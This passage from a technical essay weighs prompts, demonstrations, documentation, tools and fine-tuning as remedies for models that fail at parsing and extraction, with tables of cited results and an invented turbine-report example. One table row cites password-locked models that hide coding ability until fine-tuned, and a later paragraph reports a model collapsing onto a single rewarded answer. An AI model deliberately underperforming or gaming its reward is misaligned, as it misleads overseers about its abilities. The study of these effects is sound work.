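4. Continue training until the loss on a separate set of validation sentences stops falling, then measure the loss on test sentences.
5. Calculate EDL for heads and relations separately and divide by the number of words.
6. Repeat with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sentences, each time with several random orders.

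Suppose that 100 sentences contain 1,500 words, and that encoding the relations takes an average of 1.2 bits per word in the first pass and 0.4 bits under the final model. EDL for relations is then 1,500 × (1.2 − 0.4) = 1,200 bits. That is more than eight times the 143 bits needed for the names alone, so the model probably learned something else, such as when each relation applies. The comparison is rough because the 143-bit figure is for a perfectly efficient learner, and gradient-based training may use examples inefficiently.

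Controls would help interpret EDL. Shuffling the relations among the words should reduce their EDL to nearly zero, apart from a few bits for learning how common each relation is. Running the experiment on the same sentences under both UD and SUD would show how much EDL depends on the annotation scheme. A rare relation such as `comp:poss` would need its own total, with its own test loss, because the common relations would otherwise dominate the result.

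The equivalent of teaching multiplication in advance would be to train one copy of the model on other sentences from the treebank, with code names such as R1 to R37 in place of the relation names, then measure EDL with the real names for both that copy and an ordinary pretrained one. The first copy would already have learned the annotators' grammar and would have only the names left to learn. If the ordinary copy needed about as few bits, its errors before training probably came mostly from not having learned the names. If it needed many times more, it also had to learn how the annotators analyse sentences, though EDL alone would not show how much of that was grammar and how much was convention.

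## Choosing between a better prompt, documents, tools and fine-tuning

A developer whose model fails at a new task will probably start by changing the prompt or adding tools, which is easier than measuring EDL because that requires access to the weights and many labelled examples. The earlier cases give some idea of how much each change can help.

### How much each remedy helped

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the first score and a comparison score each remedy closed. The comparison score is a trained system's score where one exists, and otherwise a perfect score.

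| Case and model | Probably missing | Remedy | Before and after | Comparison | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning graphs, GPT-4 | Valid notation, among other things | Repair script | 0.26 → 0.40 | 0.75 to 0.79 | 26% to 29% |
| African treebanks, GPT-5.2 | Label names and attachment rules | Five random demonstrations | 16.5 → 52.5 | 77.5 | 59% |
| African treebanks, Gemma-3-12B | The same, and some of the languages | Five random demonstrations | 2.9 → 33.9 | 77.5 | 42% |
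| African treebanks, Gemma-3-12B | The same | Fine-tuning | 2.9 → 58.0 | 77.5 | 74% |
| Arabic trees, Gemini 3 Flash | Annotators' conventions | Ten similar demonstrations | 78.3 → 88.2 | 89.3 | 90% |
| Japanese case reports, MedGemma | Which phrases to tag, and how | Constrained decoding | 0.337 → 0.323 | 0.841 | None |
| Japanese case reports, MedGemma | The same | Fine-tuning | 0.337 → 0.908 | 0.841 | All |
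| FORM programs that run, Qwen3-8B | Syntax | Short guide | 0 → 34 | 100 | 34% |
| FORM programs that run, Qwen3-8B | The same | Fine-tuning | 0 → 83 | 100 | 83% |
| Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 | Reliable helper code | Written advice | 12 → 12 | 80 | None |
| Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 | The same | Advice and helper code | 12 → 64 | 80 | 76% |
| Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 | Reliable bookkeeping | Generators and command line | 29 → 79 | 80 | 98% |
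| Password-locked models, code | The password | Fine-tuning on a few solutions | Weak → strong | Score with password | Nearly all |

These percentages can't be used to rank the remedies, because the tasks, models and comparison scores all differ. The FORM rows count every program that ran, but far fewer programs gave the reference answer.

Researchers tried both fine-tuning and an alternative without training on Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuning closed more of the gap each time. But the alternatives were modest: five random examples, a constraint on the format, and 6,000 characters of documentation. All three models are also open and have at most 27 billion weights. The best results without training came from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which nobody fine-tuned on the same tasks.

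The table leaves out GPT-5.4's relation extraction because Christou and Tsoumakas didn't test any remedies for it, so we don't know how much a better prompt would help.

### Adding knowledge to a prompt

Many automatic methods for improving prompts only search for better wording. *Beyond Elicitation* (Xu, Zhang and Liu, 2025) compares such methods with one that adds missing knowledge, using two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 15 tasks from finance, law and medicine. In the paper's method, a larger model (DeepSeek-V3) examines questions the smaller model got wrong, identifies the missing knowledge and writes it into the prompt. A program keeps the new prompt only if it corrects more answers to recent questions than it makes wrong.

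Average accuracy rose from 60.1% to 67.6% for Llama and from 57.5% to 64.9% for Qwen. The methods that mainly reworded the prompt changed the average by between −1.6 and +1.4 points. Llama gained most on MedConceptsQA, a test of medical codes, where its accuracy rose from 28.3% to 51.7%. One prompt for this test included the fact that "0Z" at the end of a procedure code means "No Device", and rewording alone could not have supplied that convention to a model that had never learned it.

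Web search did nearly as well on those codes. With it, Llama scored 46.7% and Qwen scored 53.3%, which was also Qwen's score with the new method. Every score is a multiple of one sixtieth, so the test probably had 60 questions. If so, Llama answered three more questions correctly with the new method than with web search.

Adding relevant text doesn't always help. When Xu and colleagues put the most similar solved questions into the prompt, Llama's average score fell by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 4.5. A solved question about one disease rarely contains the fact needed for another. On the medical codes, which share conventions, the same method raised Llama's score by 18 points. Similar demonstrations may work well in parsing because every parsed sentence illustrates the same rules.

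The larger model also added some errors. Another model and human reviewers audited the knowledge it added and found 92.5% of it accurate, so a developer who uses such a method should check the additions.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

Current models can read far more demonstrations than GPT-3 could. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 300 demonstrations on six 200-question tests of reasoning, reading and factual knowledge. They also tried retrieving the five most similar examples for each question.

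| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5% |
| 100 fixed examples | 76.9% |
| 200 fixed examples | 77.8% |
| 300 fixed examples | 76.9% |
| Five chosen from 100 | 75.8% |
| Five chosen from 300 | 78.3% |

Five well-chosen examples did at least as well as 300 fixed ones. The differences were small, and the best set-up did not beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin on any test. The tests also used familiar answers such as "True" and "False", so the models had few conventions to learn.

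*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers in which hundreds or thousands of demonstrations improved results on difficult datasets. The parsing and extraction studies described earlier put at most ten demonstrations in a prompt. Hundreds might help much more with a long list of unfamiliar labels than they did in the cited papers, but Krazius and colleagues tested neither structured outputs nor fine-tuning.

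### Learning from a prompt and learning from training

The same information can have different effects in a prompt and in a training set. Lampinen and colleagues either put invented facts in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or fine-tuned the model on them, then asked it about things that followed from those facts. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so pretraining could not have covered them.

| Facts | Question | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
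|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, each name followed by a description | Whose description is this? | Almost always wrong | Almost always right |
| "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? | Worse | Better |
| "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are yomp and troff related? | Above chance | Much better |
| Articles about 110 invented categories | Reversals and deductions | Above chance on reversals | Moderately better |
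| The same articles | What follows about a category when only its parent category is known? | Poor | Barely better |

On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It had learned to produce certain other celebrities' names after a description, and it always chose one of those. In the fourth row, other facts in the articles may have given the model another way to find the answer.

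Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the facts in its prompt. After they added this text to the training set, fine-tuning often did better than putting the facts in the prompt. A preliminary experiment with an invented mathematical procedure gave similar results, and prompting had its largest advantage when there were few examples.

These results come from one older model, and labelling sentences differs from reversing facts. A fine-tuned parser usually applies an annotation rule in the same direction in training and in use, so it may avoid the worst of the problem. But a model trained only to name the drug that inhibits a given protein might fail when asked which proteins a given drug inhibits.

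A model can also be trained on a written rule. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on the code of some functions with worked examples, and on the code of others without any. Qwen3-14B learned a function from its code alone about as well as it did from 100 worked examples with another training method. It still executed such functions less reliably than when it had the code in its prompt. The worked examples for the functions that had them were essential, because learning to predict the text of a rule does not by itself teach a model to follow it. Fine-tuning a model on an annotation manual alone would therefore probably not make it a good annotator.

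Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model can also increase hallucination, meaning confident false statements. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Zorik Gekhman and others (2024) on this effect. New facts can be slow to learn too, as the medical codes were. For facts such as part numbers, a document or a lookup table is usually safer, and it is easier to correct.

### An order of tests

For a new failure, it makes sense to start with the test that takes the least effort and keep each improvement in place for the next one. Otherwise, fine-tuning may seem necessary when it only fixes bracket errors that an easier change could have fixed.

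| Step | If the score rises | If it doesn't | False conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repair invalid outputs | Format errors hid some correct answers | Most errors are probably in the content | A score near zero means no ability |
| 2. State the labelling rules | The model can apply rules it could not guess | The rules may be incomplete, or the annotators may not have followed them | The model can't understand the text |
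| 3. Add demonstrations | They drew out a skill, supplied conventions, or both | They may not cover the cases that go wrong | The model already knew the task |
| 4. Add documentation | The model lacked information it can use | The text may omit the relevant part or be hard to apply | Missing information wasn't the problem |
| 5. Allow tools and feedback | The model can delegate work or correct errors it sees | The feedback may not expose the errors | The model can do the task unaided |
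| 6. Fine-tune on growing amounts of data | Training drew out a skill, taught something new, or both | The examples or training settings may be poor | Any gain shows that the ability was missing |

In the first step, a repair script is better than constrained decoding because it leaves the model's original answer visible. The script may fix brackets, remove introductory text or calculate positions from quoted words, but it must not use the correct answers.

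It helps to compare demonstrations that resemble the test item with ones that don't, as Adel and colleagues did in Arabic. If the model does much better with the similar ones, they supplied more than layout.

The fifth step includes having the model check its work in stages. In *Zero-Shot Open-Schema Entity Structure Discovery*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this to extract facts from battery research papers without a fixed list of attributes. GPT-4o extracted a first set of facts, looked for values it had missed, and checked whether it could recover each part of a fact from the other parts and the text. Its F1 was 0.73, compared with 0.60 when it only saw demonstrations. The gain came from finding more facts, since recall rose from 0.48 to 0.68 while precision barely changed.

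A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.21 on the same battery papers but 0.81 on texts about politics, so a model trained for extraction may still need testing on each new subject. The battery test had only 20 documents.

Fine-tuning comes last because it can fix nearly all the earlier problems at once, so its gain is the hardest to interpret. Training on 10, 100, 1,000 and more examples at least shows how quickly the model learns.

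### Turbine repair reports

Suppose a company wants to extract every faulty part mentioned in its wind-turbine repair reports, along with the part's position in the text, a fault code and a link to the cause. For "Yaw motor tripped, brake pads worn", the output should assign T1 to the motor and W2 to the brake pads, and link the motor fault to the worn pads as its cause. The company has 4,000 labelled reports for demonstrations and training, 200 for development and 300 for a final test. When two annotators label the same reports, one annotator's labels score an F1 of 88 against the other's.

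The developer uses an open model, so fine-tuning is possible. All the scores below are invented, and each step keeps the best set-up from the step before.

| Step | Change | F1 on the development reports |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An instruction and the list of codes | 14 |
| 1 | A script repairs brackets and calculates positions | 33 |
| 2 | Two pages of labelling rules | 51 |
| 3 | Five random demonstrations | 60 |
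| 3 | Five similar demonstrations instead | 66 |
| 4 | Relevant pages of the parts catalogue | 70 |
| 5 | A program returns impossible codes and links for correction | 74 |
| 6 | Fine-tuning on 100 reports | 75 |
| 6 | Fine-tuning on 1,000 reports | 82 |
| 6 | Fine-tuning on all 4,000 reports | 86 |

The first 19 points came from changing only the script. The model's answers stayed the same, so the gain required no better understanding of turbines. The rules then added 18 points. They defined W2 as "worn" and D1 as "damaged", but didn't specify which code applied to a cracked brake pad. The similar demonstrations showed that the annotators used D1, and many of the remaining confusions between the two codes disappeared.

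The checking program helped less because it could only reject impossible answers. D1 is a possible code for a brake pad, so the program accepted it even when the pad was merely worn. Fine-tuning on 1,000 reports corrected many of these errors, which suggests that the annotators had habits that the rules and the five examples didn't convey.

The starting score was 74 points below the annotators' level. The first five steps closed 60 points of that gap (81%), and fine-tuning closed another 12 (16%). If the developer had gone straight from the first prompt to fine-tuning and reached 86, the whole 72-point gain would have looked like the result of training.

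The gain at each step depends on the order in which the components are added. The rules and the demonstrations both teach the codes, so adding the demonstrations first would have made their gain larger and the rules' gain smaller. The developer can find out which components the final system still needs by removing them one at a time. If the score stays at 86 without the rules, the fine-tuned model no longer needs them in its prompt.

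### Controls for a fine-tuning test

The developer used the 200 development reports to choose the prompt and training settings, so the scores on them are slightly too high. The 300 test reports give a fairer figure if the training set contains no near-copies of them. It is also worth testing the model on reports from a wind farm that supplied no training data, and asking for the answer in a second format.

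| Final test | Best prompt with tools | Fine-tuned on 4,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Same wind farms, same format | 73 | 85 |
| New wind farm, same format | 72 | 78 |
| Same wind farms, answer as a table | 72 | 61 |

The advantage of fine-tuning falls from 12 points to 6 at the new wind farm. Part of what the model learned probably applies only to the writers or equipment at the original sites. In the table format, the fine-tuned model does worse than the prompted one. Its knowledge of turbine faults may have become tied to one layout rather than lost. Training on both layouts would test this.

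The last control is to train a much weaker model on the same data. Suppose a model with half a billion weights scores 20 after training on 100 reports and 82 after all 4,000, while the larger model scored 75 and 86. The large gap at 100 reports shows how much the larger model benefited from what it already knew and from its ability to use the prompt. With 4,000 reports, even the weak model can learn most of the task from the data, so the larger model's 86 is weak evidence of what it knew before training.

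In the Japanese case reports, fine-tuning took even the smallest model from near zero to a high score. A weak model's failure is harder to interpret, because the data may lack the necessary information or the model may be too small to learn from it.

### Comparing models after equal fine-tuning

A developer who decides to fine-tune also has to choose a model, and scores from before fine-tuning can mislead because pretraining prepares some models for a test better than others, even if none has seen the questions. For example, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples.

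Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, which removed the newer models' lead. They also deliberately created a similar lead by fine-tuning copies of older models on task data. The copies' advantage over the originals disappeared once both groups received the same further training. Equal training also moved the 56 models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking.

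However, equal scores after training don't prove that the models had equal knowledge before it. The mathematics training set contained about 600,000 examples, which could have taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. This matters for judging what the original model could do, though hardly for a developer choosing a model to train.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no overall agreement. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, a tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order, and a tau of 0.76 means 88%.

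Among models without instruction tuning, those that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning generally ranked higher afterwards. This suggests that the agreement reflects something about the models, not just the extra training. However, the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice, and Zhang and colleagues excluded six because of anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Agreement might be lower on tasks that are harder to train.

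*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that under mild conditions this kind of test ranks models by their underlying quality even when developers prepare strategically. In practice, many benchmarks have no training data, and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models. The same data also may not prepare all models equally. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that very long pretraining can make later training less effective.

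The choice of training data also matters. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They propose a method that needs only one labelled example. Reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the format. The model then answers each unlabelled test question 32 times, and the training rewards the most common answer.

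On a test of diagnosis from hospital records, this raised the accuracy of MedGemma-3-4B from 69.4% to 86%. Wang and Heckel conclude that a model can do poorly because the task is unfamiliar, and not only because it lacks medical knowledge. Another model needed the single labelled example, and without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. In a separate check on mathematics problems, models did about as well on questions left out of this training as on those used in it.

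The method would be risky for structured outputs. Wang and Heckel say it doesn't suit code generation, and 32 attempts at a long graph would rarely match exactly. If a model consistently writes `inception` for TACRED, a majority vote would also reward the wrong label.

### When fine-tuning is needed

Fine-tuning is needed for a particular model when the following conditions all hold:

1. The model still falls short of the required score with repaired outputs, clear rules, well-chosen demonstrations, relevant documents and any useful tools.
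2. The remaining errors depend on conventions or skills that the available prompts don't convey reliably. Examples are hundreds of small labelling decisions that no manual records.
3. No program can detect those errors, or the model can't correct them when a program does.
4. Training on labelled examples improves results on held-out data of the kind the system will receive.

These conditions have to be checked for each model, since a stronger model might need only a prompt. A company that must keep its data on its own machines may have to fine-tune a small local model for a task that a frontier model could do without fine-tuning. Nobody can calculate in advance whether the formal limits on prompts apply to a particular model and task, so those limits don't settle the choice.

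If a prompted system already meets the target, fine-tuning may still be cheaper. Suppose labelling and training cost $3,000, and the trained model needs 6,000 fewer prompt tokens per report at $0.50 per million tokens. It saves $0.003 per report and covers its cost after a million reports. If the company changes its fault codes before then, it may have to relabel the training data and train the model again, whereas it could update a prompt in an afternoon.
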